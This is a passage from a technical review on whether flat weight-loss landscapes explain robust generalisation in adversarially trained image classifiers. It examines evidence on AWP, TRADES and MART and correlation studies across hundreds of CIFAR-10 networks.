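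To test this, they multiplied the final-layer weights of ordinarily trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make the networks more confident and, by this measure, flatter. Under a very weak attack, the loss rose less in the flatter networks. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then jumped. But rescaling doesn't change which class a network predicts, so the flatter networks misclassified exactly the same attacked images, and their more stable loss did not make them more robustly accurate.

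Under a stronger attack, ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, sharpness rose as the attack approached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The attacked images had ended up in regions where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley". They conclude that flatness protects only a small neighbourhood around the images where it is measured.

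Opazo shows that the published guarantee can fail even within this neighbourhood. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients for individual images cancel one another but needn't be zero. In his example, three identical inputs, $x=1$, have different labels: two have the label 1 and one has the label 0. The best classifier assigns label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving an input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that Walter and colleagues' expression allows.

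His repair restores the gradient term. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes in the final layer. For any shift $v$ of the features,

$$\ell(h+v)-\ell(h)\le\|g\|\,\|v\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|v\|^2 .$$

In the example, this allows the loss to rise by 0.00232, which matches the actual rise to three significant figures. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the guaranteed radius shrinks from 0.0299 to 0.00043. To extend the guarantee from features to input images, we would also need a valid value of $L$.

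The repaired bound doesn't contain the flatness measured at the image. Its curvature term depends only on the final-layer weights, and for small shifts the gradient term dominates. Opazo tested how much this matters on five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images. When he shifted the features by 0.1% of their length, the gradient term, which the original expression omits, was typically 10.6 times as large as that expression's curvature term. The repaired bound is also loose for larger shifts. At 1%, it typically allowed 38 times the actual rise in loss.

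This correction invalidates the theorem's proof but not the experiments, though it makes the scaling experiment harder to interpret. On images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, a large scaling factor shrinks both the gradient and the curvature, so either could explain the stable loss. Either way, stability around the images where flatness is measured doesn't measure how robustness changes between training and test images.

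### Whether adversarial training flattens the surface

Theoretical and experimental results conflict on how adversarial training affects the weight loss landscape. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* that larger perturbation budgets make the landscape sharper.

In logistic regression with a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation points directly against the weights. Let $x'$ be the resulting adversarial example and $q$ the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label on it. By their derivation, the Hessian of the robust loss for one image is

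$$q(1-q)\,x'x'^{\top}+\frac{q\,\epsilon}{\|w\|}\Big(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}\Big).$$

The part with the factor $\epsilon$ exists because the attack changes direction when the weights do. It adds curvature in every direction perpendicular to the weights.

To prove that larger budgets sharpen the landscape, Yamada and colleagues assume that the same finite weights minimise the loss on each image separately. This requires the attack to cancel every image exactly ($x'=0$), so all the images would have to have length $\epsilon$ and lie along a single line, which real data never do. All the curvature at such a point comes from the attack's response, so the surface would be perfectly flat if the adversarial examples stayed fixed. The theorem therefore covers only a degenerate case, though the formula still gives a plausible mechanism for sharpening.

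Their experiments are more general. In logistic regression on handwritten zeros and ones, the largest Hessian eigenvalues grew almost linearly with the budget, whereas random noise had little effect on the landscape. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the landscape also became sharper as the budget grew. The gap between training and test accuracy rose from 5.1 points without an attack to 12.8 at 8/255 and 22.0 at 16/255.

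These results don't isolate the effect of sharpness on the gap, because a larger budget makes the learning problem harder and also changes the robust loss whose sharpness Yamada and colleagues plot. In logistic regression, test accuracy was usually higher than training accuracy (96.64% against 95.40% at the largest budget). Yamada and colleagues count the growing absolute difference between the two as a growing gap, but it is not a loss of robustness on new images.

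Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, instead tracked sharpness during training, measured as the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In ordinary training by gradient descent on the full dataset with a fixed step size $\eta$, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then fluctuates around that value. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes theories that use this link between step size and flatness to derive generalisation bounds. It also shows that bounds covering all minima below some level of curvature become useless if that level is too high.

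In adversarial training, Feng and Paudice saw sharpness first rise, then oscillate with a downward trend, often to well below $2/\eta$. This happened in four types of network on CIFAR-10, under both $\ell_\infty$ and Euclidean attacks. When they replaced the attacks with small random perturbations, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so a changing training set alone doesn't explain the decline.

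They proved a similar result for a toy problem with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the robust loss

$$\max_{|\delta|\le c}\ \ell_{\mathrm{Huber}}\big((x+\delta)\,y\big).$$

The Huber loss is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Without an attack, every point with $x=0$ or $y=0$ is a minimum, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle where the sharpness is close to $2/\eta$. With an attack, only points with $y=0$ are minima, because the attack can raise the loss at any other $y$. The sharpness at these minima is $(|x|+c)^2$. From the starting points in the analysis, and with a small enough $\eta$, gradient descent also makes $x$ small, so the final sharpness is at most of order $\eta+c^2$.

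The two studies measure different surfaces. Feng and Paudice hold the adversarial examples fixed when they calculate the Hessian for neural networks, so they leave out the curvature that comes from the attack's response to the weights. In logistic regression, that is the part that grows with the budget. The fixed surface could therefore get flatter during training while the surface with regenerated examples stays sharp or gets sharper.

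The decline in sharpness that Feng and Paudice found also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' standard AT run, in which the landscape became sharper after epoch 103. Feng and Paudice used the full dataset at every step, squared error and a constant step size, whereas Wu and colleagues used small batches, cross-entropy and a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. That cut raises the stability limit $2/\eta$ tenfold, which allows training to enter sharper regions. The sharpening may therefore come partly from the learning-rate schedule, and the fact that it coincided with robust overfitting doesn't show that sharpness caused the overfitting.

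## Whether flatter models generalise more robustly

Theory doesn't settle whether flatness improves robust generalisation, so researchers have measured both in trained networks. In two studies, flatter networks were usually more robust on test images. A third study, of 1,344 networks, found either almost no relationship or that flatter networks generalised worse. The studies differ in how they define good generalisation, which images they use to measure flatness, and which networks they compare.

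### Loss plots for five training methods

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plots the loss landscapes of five PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one each with standard AT, early-stopped AT, TRADES, MART and robust self-training. Standard AT, run to the end of training, had the sharpest landscape and the largest robust generalisation gap. Across all five networks, a smaller gap went with a flatter landscape.

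The same pattern appeared within a single AT run, where the landscape was flat before robust overfitting began and became sharper as the gap widened. Wu and colleagues saw this with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under Euclidean attacks, and with learning-rate schedules without sudden cuts.

However, early-stopped AT did not have the highest test robustness, even though it had the flattest landscape and the smallest robust generalisation gap. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its low training robustness, and conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if training robustness is also high.

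This is a problem for the comparison because weaker fitting of the training images can shrink the gap by itself. If the networks that fit less closely are also flatter, the plots will show flatness and a small gap together. Ranking five networks by eye can't show whether flatness or weaker fitting explains the small gap.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) includes a similar plot for a method that replaces one-hot labels with softer targets. These come partly from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the trained network's. At the best checkpoint, a ResNet-18 had 50.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the softer targets and 48.81% with standard AT. The network trained on softer targets also had a flatter loss landscape on test images, but its robust loss was higher on average because the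 plot still used one-hot labels. Which of two networks generalises better can therefore depend on whether one compares robust loss or robust accuracy.

### Measured flatness and robust test loss

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness in more than 70 networks instead of judging it visually. Most were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and they differed in the loss, optimiser, activation function, batch size, regularisation or data. By default, the team trained each network without early stopping.

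Average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images. Lower values mean a flatter surface, so flatter networks usually had lower robust test loss. The correlation for worst-case flatness was only 0.54. A straight-line fit would account for 72% of the variation in robust test loss using average-case flatness and 29% using worst-case flatness (the squared correlations). When Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness on the clean loss, its correlation with robust test loss fell to 0.27, so the flatness measurement has to include the attack.

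The table shows some of these networks at the end of training. The gap is robust test error minus robust training error, both under AutoAttack.

| Method | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust test loss | Robust test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 1.21 | 6.48 | 3.91 | 62.8% | 52.1 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | about 1.7 | 56.7% | 40.9 |
| MART | 0.73 | 3.17 | 2.58 | 61.0% | 40.2 |
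| AT with extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 48.9% | 5.7 |
| AT with label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 2.12 | 61.2% | 53.2 |
| AT with SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 3.81 | 60.0% | 54.4 |
| AT with batches of 8 images | 1.55 | 12.27 | about 2.2 | 58.2% | 26.8 |

TRADES, MART and extra images all made the network flatter than standard AT did, by both measures, and all three reduced its robust test loss. These measurements confirm what Wu and colleagues had inferred from plots, at least for networks trained to the end.

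Stutz and colleagues chose robust loss as their main outcome because robust error misses many changes in an overfitted network. A weakness of this choice is that when the loss is above about 2.3, the level of a uniform guess, a lower loss mostly means that the network is less confident in its mistakes. MART reduced the loss by a third relative to AT, but its robust error was only 1.8 points lower. Flatness can therefore correlate strongly with robust loss but much more weakly with robust accuracy.

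### Label smoothing, SiLU and small batches

Label smoothing shows the difference. In the table's setting, the target gives the correct class a probability of 70% and divides the other 30% equally among the remaining nine. Stutz and colleagues used these targets for the weight updates but not for the attack. Compared with AT, label smoothing nearly halved both the average-case flatness measure and robust loss. But it reduced robust error by only 1.6 points, or 16 of the 1,000 test images, and its gap was slightly larger.

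Stronger smoothing didn't change this. As the probability moved to wrong classes rose from 10% to 20% and 30%, average-case flatness fell from 0.85 to 0.69 and 0.65 (lower is flatter), and robust loss fell from 2.48 to 2.26 and 2.12. Robust error showed no clear trend, at 61.0%, 62.4% and 61.2%. The network also became less confident, which probably explains much of the change in the flatness measure, since smaller logits can make the loss surface flatter without changing any decision.

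SiLU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation function. The SiLU network was sharper than the AT baseline in the average case (1.71 against 1.21) but flatter in the worst case (4.20 against 6.48), and its robust error was 2.8 points lower. Stutz and colleagues write that SiLU and similar functions seem to improve flatness, but their results support this only for the worst-case measure. The lower robust error fits the flatness explanation on the worst-case measure but not on the average-case one, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

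Weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a fixed range, produced a similar conflict. Tightening the range from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered robust error from 59.6% to 56.5%. Average-case flatness got worse, from 0.26 to 0.41, while worst-case flatness improved, from 7.41 to 4.58. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a method needs at least some flatness in either the average or the worst case to improve robustness. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because only a robust network that is sharp by both measures would count against it.

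Training with batches of eight images produced a network that was sharper than the AT baseline by both measures, with a worst-case value almost twice as high. But its robust error was 4.6 points lower, its robust loss was much lower, and its gap was about half as large. This is a single training run, but a difference of 46 test images is hard to dismiss as sampling error. Flatter networks may do better on average, but a network can improve on standard AT while becoming sharper.

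### A comparison of 1,344 networks

The main evidence against the flatness explanation comes from a larger experiment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied eight settings:

- the architecture (a ResNet-18 or one of two Wide ResNets);
- the training method (ordinary training, AT, TRADES or MART);
- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10);
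- the optimiser (ordinary gradient descent or AWP);
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256);
- data augmentation, extra data and early stopping (each on or off).

They measured the robust generalisation gap under PGD-10 and compared it with more than 20 properties of each network. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, they calculated these properties on training images, because a theory of generalisation should predict test performance from the training set.

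To compare rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. Take every possible pair of networks and check whether the network with the higher value of some measure also has the larger gap. If $C$ pairs agree in this way and $D$ pairs have the opposite order, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. Four networks form six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, $\tau$ is 0.67.

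If flatness narrows the gap, sharper networks should have larger gaps, so $\tau$ should be positive for any measure that rises with sharpness. For average-case flatness, $\tau$ was −0.36, meaning the sharper network had the smaller gap in about 68% of pairs. Training robust loss was much more strongly related to the gap, with a $\tau$ of −0.78, meaning the network with the lower training loss had the larger gap in about 89% of pairs.

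A single $\tau$ for all the networks mixes the effects of eight settings. An earlier study of ordinary training dealt with this by changing one setting at a time, calculating $\tau$ within each small group of networks, and averaging the results. When Kim and colleagues tried this, they found that $\tau$ varied too much between groups for the average to be informative. For average-case flatness, changing only the training method gave a mean $\tau$ of −0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.41.

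They therefore added a conditional version that does the reverse. It fixes one setting $k$, such as the training method, at a value $v$, pools all the networks that share this value, and calculates their $\tau$. It then averages over the $m$ possible values of the setting:

$$\pi_k=\frac1m\sum_{v}\tau\big(\text{all networks with setting }k=v\big).$$

Pooling networks trained with AT, TRADES and MART could hide a positive relationship within each method. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks trained with the same method, the correlation for average-case flatness was −0.24. It was negative whichever of the eight settings they fixed, but it was closest to zero, at −0.10, when they fixed the number of attack steps. Part of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from mixing networks trained against one-step and ten-step attacks.

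The next table gives $\tau$ between the gap and several measures. In the first four rows, a positive value supports the flatness explanation. The middle column includes only networks with a training robust loss of at most 1.5, which removes those with little robustness. The last column averages $\tau$ over groups of networks whose training robust losses differ by at most 0.1.

| Measure on training images under attack | All networks | Robust networks only | Similar training robust loss |
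|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case flatness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Rise in loss after one harmful weight step | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, with the step scaled to the weights | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity of robust error to weight noise | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Training robust loss | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |

Among robust networks, most flatness measures have close to zero correlation with the robust generalisation gap, while training robust loss remains strongly linked to it. Kim and colleagues also tested whether flatness adds anything to a linear prediction of the gap from training robust loss. With average-case flatness as a second variable, the model explained 87% of the variation among robust networks. It explained the same share with the number of parameters instead of flatness, and 91% with the best second variables, which included the size of the loss gradient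 with respect to the input.

Flatness measures were more useful for predicting test robust accuracy itself. The best regression used training robust loss and sensitivity to weight noise, and explained 48% of the variation. Kim and colleagues don't report whether accuracy rose or fell with sensitivity to weight noise in this regression, so it isn't clear whether flatter or sharper networks were more accurate.

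### Why sensitivity to weight noise looks successful

Sensitivity to weight noise is the only flatness measure that correlates strongly and positively with the gap in the full collection. The measure is $1/\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the largest noise level at which random changes to the weights raise the error by less than ten percentage points on average. A network with a high value tolerates little noise, so the formula implies that higher values mean sharper networks, although Kim and colleagues describe them as flatter. Going by the formula, the correlation of 0.59 means that sharper networks tend to have larger gaps, as the flatness explanation predicts.

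Much of this correlation comes from networks that aren't robust at all. If an ordinarily trained network misclassifies every training image under attack, noise can't raise its error any further, so it tolerates unlimited noise and its $1/\sigma'$ is close to zero. Its gap is also zero, because its error on the test images is also 100%. A robust network's error can rise, so its $1/\sigma'$ is higher, and it usually has a gap as well.

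Kim and colleagues' data fit this account. Their non-robust networks had values below 5 and their robust networks had values above 5. The count of 1,344 networks also implies that 192 were trained normally, since normal training has no attack steps to vary. Including these networks produces a positive correlation even if flatness is unrelated to generalisation.

Leaving out the non-robust networks lowered the correlation to 0.26, and comparing only networks with the same stopping rule lowered it further, to 0.08. Much of the remaining correlation therefore reflects the difference between early-stopped and fully trained networks, which Wu et al. and Stutz et al. had already seen within individual training runs.

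### Robust test loss and the accuracy gap

The choice of outcome is not enough to explain why Stutz and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues. Stutz and colleagues correlated flatness with robust test loss, while Kim and colleagues correlated it with the accuracy gap. But Stutz and colleagues also published robust errors for 19 selected methods, and in these figures their average-case flatness measure has a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy gap, with flatter networks having smaller gaps. In Kim and colleagues' collection, flatter networks had larger gaps.

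The mix of networks explains part of this reversal. Kim and colleagues found a $\tau$ of −0.42 between average-case flatness and test robust accuracy, so flatter networks tended to be more accurate under attack, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues. Flatter networks also tended to have larger gaps. The non-robust networks have the lowest possible test robustness and the smallest possible gap, so if they are also sharp, including them links flatness to both higher robust accuracy and a larger gap. Without them, the correlation with the gap weakened from −0.36 to −0.15.

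### Training images and test images

Which images researchers measure flatness on probably matters more. The AT network of Stutz and colleagues had a robust loss of only 0.17 on training images but 3.91 on test images, where it made many confident mistakes.

A shift in the weights can change the loss a lot on a confident mistake but very little on a confident correct answer. Overfitting could therefore make a network sharper on test images and flatter on training images. This would produce a positive correlation in Stutz and colleagues' data and a negative one in Kim and colleagues' data, although neither group tested this explanation directly.

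Stutz and colleagues repeated their analysis with flatness measured on training images. Flatter networks in their collection still tended to have lower robust test loss, but the relationship was weaker. The choice of images therefore accounts for some of the disagreement.

A 2026 experiment with ordinary training shows that networks can rank differently for flatness on training images than on test images. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* compared CIFAR-100 networks trained with random weight noise to networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against harmful weight shifts. One random-noise network looked flatter than all the SAM networks on training images, but two SAM networks looked flatter than it on test images.

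Training images are better for testing the flatness explanation because the valley argument and the PAC-Bayes bound both concern flatness on the training set. A measure calculated on test images already contains information about the mistakes it is supposed to predict, so its high correlation with test loss helps describe overfitted networks but is weaker evidence that flatness causes robust generalisation.

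A loss surface that is flat under the training attack can be steep under a stronger one, so the choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examined networks as they lost their resistance to PGD during training. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, it moved the weights in a straight line from a running average to their current values and recomputed the attack at each point. The loss under the training attack stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%.

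### Early stopping and pooled comparisons

Most of the networks behind the 0.85 correlation were trained without early stopping, so they differed greatly in how far they had overfitted. Stutz and colleagues found that whenever early stopping improved robustness, it also made networks flatter. Their correlation may therefore mainly reflect the difference between networks that overfitted badly and those that didn't.

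They also measured eight public models from RobustBench, all early-stopped. These were generally flatter and more robust than their own networks, which they took as further confirmation. But among the eight, the flatter models tended to do worse. The average-case flatness measure, which is lower for flatter models, has a correlation of −0.84 with robust test loss and −0.53 with robust error under AutoAttack. Leaving out the unusually flat model trained with hypersphere embedding changes the correlation with loss only to −0.78.

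The eight models differ in architecture and training data, so they can't establish that flatness is harmful, but they do show how pooling can mislead. Comparing early-stopped models with overfitted ones gives a different answer from comparing early-stopped models with each other. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Kim and colleagues found a related effect of early stopping when they measured sharpness on clean training images. Among fully trained networks with low training robust loss, the sharper ones had clearly smaller robust generalisation gaps. This relationship almost vanished among early-stopped networks. Sharper networks did not have larger gaps in either group.

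Average-case flatness still had a $\tau$ of −0.24 when they fixed the training method, so pooling different methods doesn't explain the negative correlations in their study. Mixing robust with non-robust networks, and one-step with ten-step attacks, seems to have had a larger effect. Removing these differences moves the correlation towards zero but doesn't produce the strong positive relationship that Stutz and colleagues reported.

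### Flatness and how closely a network fits its training images

The two collections agree better after adjustment for how closely each network fits its training images. Across Stutz and colleagues' 19 methods, the measure of average-case flatness, which is lower for flatter networks, has a correlation of −0.86 with robust error on the training images. Flatter networks made more training errors, which could itself explain their smaller generalisation gaps.

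Across these 19 networks, average-case flatness has a correlation of 0.66 with robust test error, but only 0.05 after a linear adjustment for training robust error. With so few networks, the true adjusted correlation could still be moderately positive or negative. But the result is similar in Kim and colleagues' much larger collection, where none of the four flatness measures in the table above has a $\tau$ higher than 0.05 among networks with similar training robust loss.

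This adjustment doesn't rule out an effect of flatness. If flatness makes a network fit its training images less closely, and the looser fit improves test robustness, then adjusting for training error removes part of the effect we want to measure. The correlations show only that flatness predicts little beyond what training error or training loss already predicts.

Better fitting can also outweigh a loss of flatness. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compared ways of dividing adversarial training among several computers. In centralised training, all the computers update one shared network, while in decentralised training each keeps its own copy and exchanges weights only with its neighbours. The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with several perturbation budgets.

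The decentralised networks were flatter than the centralised ones with small budgets, but sometimes sharper with larger budgets. Even then, they had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with large batches. Cao and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to optimisation, because centralised training reduced the training loss less effectively with large batches and strong attacks. They still consider flatness important for robustness, but not the only factor.

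### What the correlations show about TRADES and MART

For networks trained to the end, the evidence on TRADES gives fairly good support to the idea that flatter models generalise more robustly. Stutz and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$, the weight on the KL term.

| $\beta$ | Average-case flatness | Robust test error | Robust training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 61.9% | 20.7% |
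| 3 | 0.71 | 59.1% | 15.5% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 56.7% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 55.0% | 18.8% |

Each increase in $\beta$ made the network flatter and reduced its test error. Training error doesn't follow the same order, so weaker fitting alone can't explain the trend. But $\beta$ also changes the training loss directly and can make predictions less confident, so the table doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement. With $\beta=1$, TRADES was already much flatter than AT (0.78 against 1.21), yet its test error was only 0.9 points lower.

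The MART results give less support to a link between flatness and robust generalisation. At weights $\lambda$ of 1, 3, 6 and 9, average-case flatness was 0.87, 1.01, 0.74 and 0.70 (lower is flatter), and robust test error was 61.2%, 59.6%, 61.0% and 58.8%. The sharpest of these networks, at $\lambda = 3$, had the second-lowest error. MART also had almost the same gap between training and test error as TRADES, although TRADES was flatter and had lower error on both.

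Kim and colleagues make a more direct comparison by varying only the training method and holding the other seven settings fixed. Because they include only robust networks, each group should contain just AT, TRADES and MART. Within these groups, average-case flatness had an average $\tau$ of 0.12, so the sharper network had the larger gap in roughly 56% of pairs. The standard deviation was 0.60, close to the 0.64 expected from random rankings of three networks. Average-case flatness is therefore little help in predicting which of the three methods produces the smallest gap.

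The evidence that flatness explains robustness is weakest for TRADES's small lead over AT when both stop early. Among the public early-stopped models, the original TRADES network had an average-case flatness of 0.61, while a standard AT network from Engstrom and colleagues' software library had 0.23. The TRADES network was sharper by this measure but had lower robust error, 46.4% against 49.2%. Their architectures differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but it provides no evidence that TRADES is more robust because it is flatter.

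## What happens when flatness is imposed directly

Flatness and robustness can be correlated because something else affects both, such as how closely a network fits its training images. Flattening the loss surface directly avoids part of this problem. If flatness causes robust generalisation, flattening the surface should raise a network's robust accuracy on test images, and a method that already works through flatness should gain less from further flattening. This is a good test only if the procedure changes little besides flatness. If it also makes the network less confident or stops it from fitting some images, the cause is again uncertain.

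### The AWP algorithm

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is the main method for flattening the surface during adversarial training. Wu and colleagues wanted to minimise the robust loss $\rho(w)$ plus the amount by which a weight shift $v$ raises it, $\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$. The two copies of $\rho(w)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \rho(w+v)\quad\text{with}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l.$$

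The bound $\gamma$ is relative because layers differ in scale. For each batch of images, the default algorithm has four steps:

1. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD on the current network.
2. Keep these adversarial images fixed, calculate the gradient $g$ of their average loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer uphill by $v_l=\gamma\|w_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$.
3. Calculate a new gradient at the shifted weights and take an ordinary descent step from there.
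4. Subtract $v$, so that the shift itself does not remain in the network.

The last two steps amount to updating the original weights with a gradient taken from a worse point nearby:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\rho(w+v).$$

Suppose a layer has the weights $(3,4)$, whose norm is 5, and the gradient is $(0,2)$. With $\gamma=0.01$, AWP shifts the weights by $(0,0.05)$. If the gradient at $(3,4.05)$ is $(0.1,2.3)$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the new weights are $(2.99,3.77)$. Without AWP they would be $(3,3.8)$. The second weight moves further with AWP because the loss gets steeper in the direction of the shift.

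For a small shift, the new gradient is approximately $g+Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian. If the layer norms are held constant, this is also the gradient of

$$\rho(w)+\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\,\|g_l\|,$$

so AWP acts roughly like a penalty on the length of the gradient. The penalty still applies near a minimum of the whole training loss, because the gradients of individual batches are rarely zero there.

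Wu and colleagues found that AWP works about as well with one uphill step as with five or ten, and that one step lengthens training by only about 8%. When they combine AWP with TRADES or MART, they use that method's attack and training loss throughout, so AWP flattens a somewhat different surface in each case.

### AutoAttack scores with and without AWP

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* gives results for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with $\gamma=0.005$. The last column gives results under CW, the PGD attack that maximises a difference of logits.

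| Method | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Gain | Gain under CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 | 1.77 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 | 2.87 |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.13 | 1.79 |
| Robust self-training | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.52 | 1.15 |

AWP raised robust accuracy in all four cases. The scores come from each network's best checkpoint, so the gains aren't simply due to comparing an overfitted network with one that stopped early. The gain for robust self-training is small enough to be partly chance, since the standard error of such a difference on 10,000 images is roughly 0.3 points.

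AWP also lowered a PreAct ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best checkpoint. But under a Euclidean attack budget, it raised clean accuracy slightly, from 89.57% to 90.18%.

### Does TRADES already supply what AWP adds?

If TRADES beats standard AT because it reaches flatter regions, adding AWP to both should narrow the gap, since AT would gain much of the flatness TRADES already has. In the AutoAttack results, the gap instead grew from 0.48 to 2.13 points.

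The size of this increase is doubtful, because the TRADES score without AWP probably comes from the original released model, whose code sets a lower weight decay than Wu and colleagues used. Pang and colleagues measured both TRADES and AT at the higher weight decay. Compared with those scores, AWP adds 2.34 points to TRADES and 1.85 to AT, which is a much smaller difference.

Independent runs support the same conclusion. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained Wide ResNets with and without AWP. AWP added 2.25 points to TRADES and 1.27 to AT under CW, and about 3.1 points to both under PGD-20. AWP therefore seems to help TRADES at least as much as it helps AT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flatness alone explains the advantage of TRADES.

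Robust self-training fits that idea better. It gained the least from AWP in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and in the runs by Yu, Han and colleagues, AWP lowered its accuracy under CW from 61.14% to 60.55%. Robust self-training uses the same loss as TRADES but adds extra images, so those images are the most likely reason that AWP helps it less. They may already make the surface flat, as Stutz and colleagues' measurements suggest. But extra images also prevent robust overfitting, so AWP may help less because there is less overfitting to prevent.

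The comparison of gains assumes that flatness is a single quantity with diminishing returns, which may be wrong. TRADES might flatten the surface in most random directions and AWP in the steepest ones, so that the two complement each other. The same $\gamma$ may also affect one method more strongly than another. Wu and colleagues found that AT and TRADES reach their highest robustness at different values of $\gamma$. The results are evidence against a simple shared cause, but they don't rule out flatness as one of several causes.

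### Flatter networks that are less robust

Wu and colleagues also replaced AWP's harmful weight shifts with random ones, varying their relative size $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 2. Random shifts had to be far larger to flatten the surface. The loss plots became flatter only from about $\gamma=0.6$, and at $\gamma=1$ they looked about as flat as AWP's at $\gamma=0.005$.

Random shifts flattened the plots without making the network more robust. They barely changed test robustness at $\gamma\le0.3$ and reduced it from $\gamma=0.6$. AWP clearly improved test robustness for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.01. Two networks can therefore have similarly flat plots while only one is more robust than standard AT.

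AWP can also flatten the loss surface too much. At $\gamma=0.02$, the strongest setting that Wu and colleagues plotted, the network had the flattest surface and the smallest robust generalisation gap, but its robustness fell on both training and test images.

Wu and colleagues give the same explanation as for early-stopped AT, that flatness helps only if training robustness also stays high. Large random weight shifts do make training much harder, and training robustness fell severely. The results can therefore be consistent with a benefit from flatness, but that benefit is hard to test because the same shifts both flatten the surface and weaken the fit. A stricter test would compare flat and sharp networks with equal training robustness.

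Because the plots follow random directions, the experiment shows only that flatness in those directions isn't enough for robustness. Worst-case flatness might still be enough. The result complicates the correlational evidence, because average-case flatness was the measure that closely tracked robust test loss in Stutz and colleagues' collection.

Random noise can still help if training uses it differently. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, started from TRADES and added Gaussian noise $u$ to the weights. Instead of simply training the noisy network, they approximated its output on an image $s$ by

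$$f_{w+u}(s)\approx f_w(s)+\nabla_w f_w(s)^\top u+\tfrac12\,u^\top\nabla_w^2 f_w(s)\,u,$$

and penalised differences between the clean and adversarial images in each term separately. On a Wide ResNet, this raised the AutoAttack score of TRADES from 53.0% to 54.2%, and that of TRADES with AWP from 56.2% to 57.4%. The gains on a smaller network, MobileNetV2, were 1.4 and 1.7 points, but on VGG16 they were only 0.1 and 0.2.

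These results show that random weight noise can be useful, but they are weak evidence that flatness explains robust generalisation. The extra terms train the network's clean and adversarial outputs to respond to noise in the same way, which is different from limiting how much the noise raises the robust loss. Jin and colleagues also illustrate the flatter landscape mainly with plots that vary the input, and a flat input landscape doesn't imply a flat weight landscape.

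### Limiting the fit to easy images

AWP might work by stopping the network from fitting easy training images too closely, with flatness as a side effect. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* argues for a similar explanation. Yu, Han and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with weight shifts from one eighth to eight times a reference size. Small shifts raised the best test robustness somewhat, and large ones lowered it substantially. From this, the researchers concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

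Their scores partly support this. Under PGD-20, AWP raised robustness from 45.08% to 54.64% at the last checkpoint, but only from 52.32% to 55.54% at the best checkpoint. About two thirds of the gain at the end of training disappears when both networks are compared at their best checkpoints. The remaining 3.2 points could also come from less overfitting. Standard AT peaks when the harm from overfitting begins to outweigh the benefit of further learning, so a method that delays overfitting can also raise the peak.

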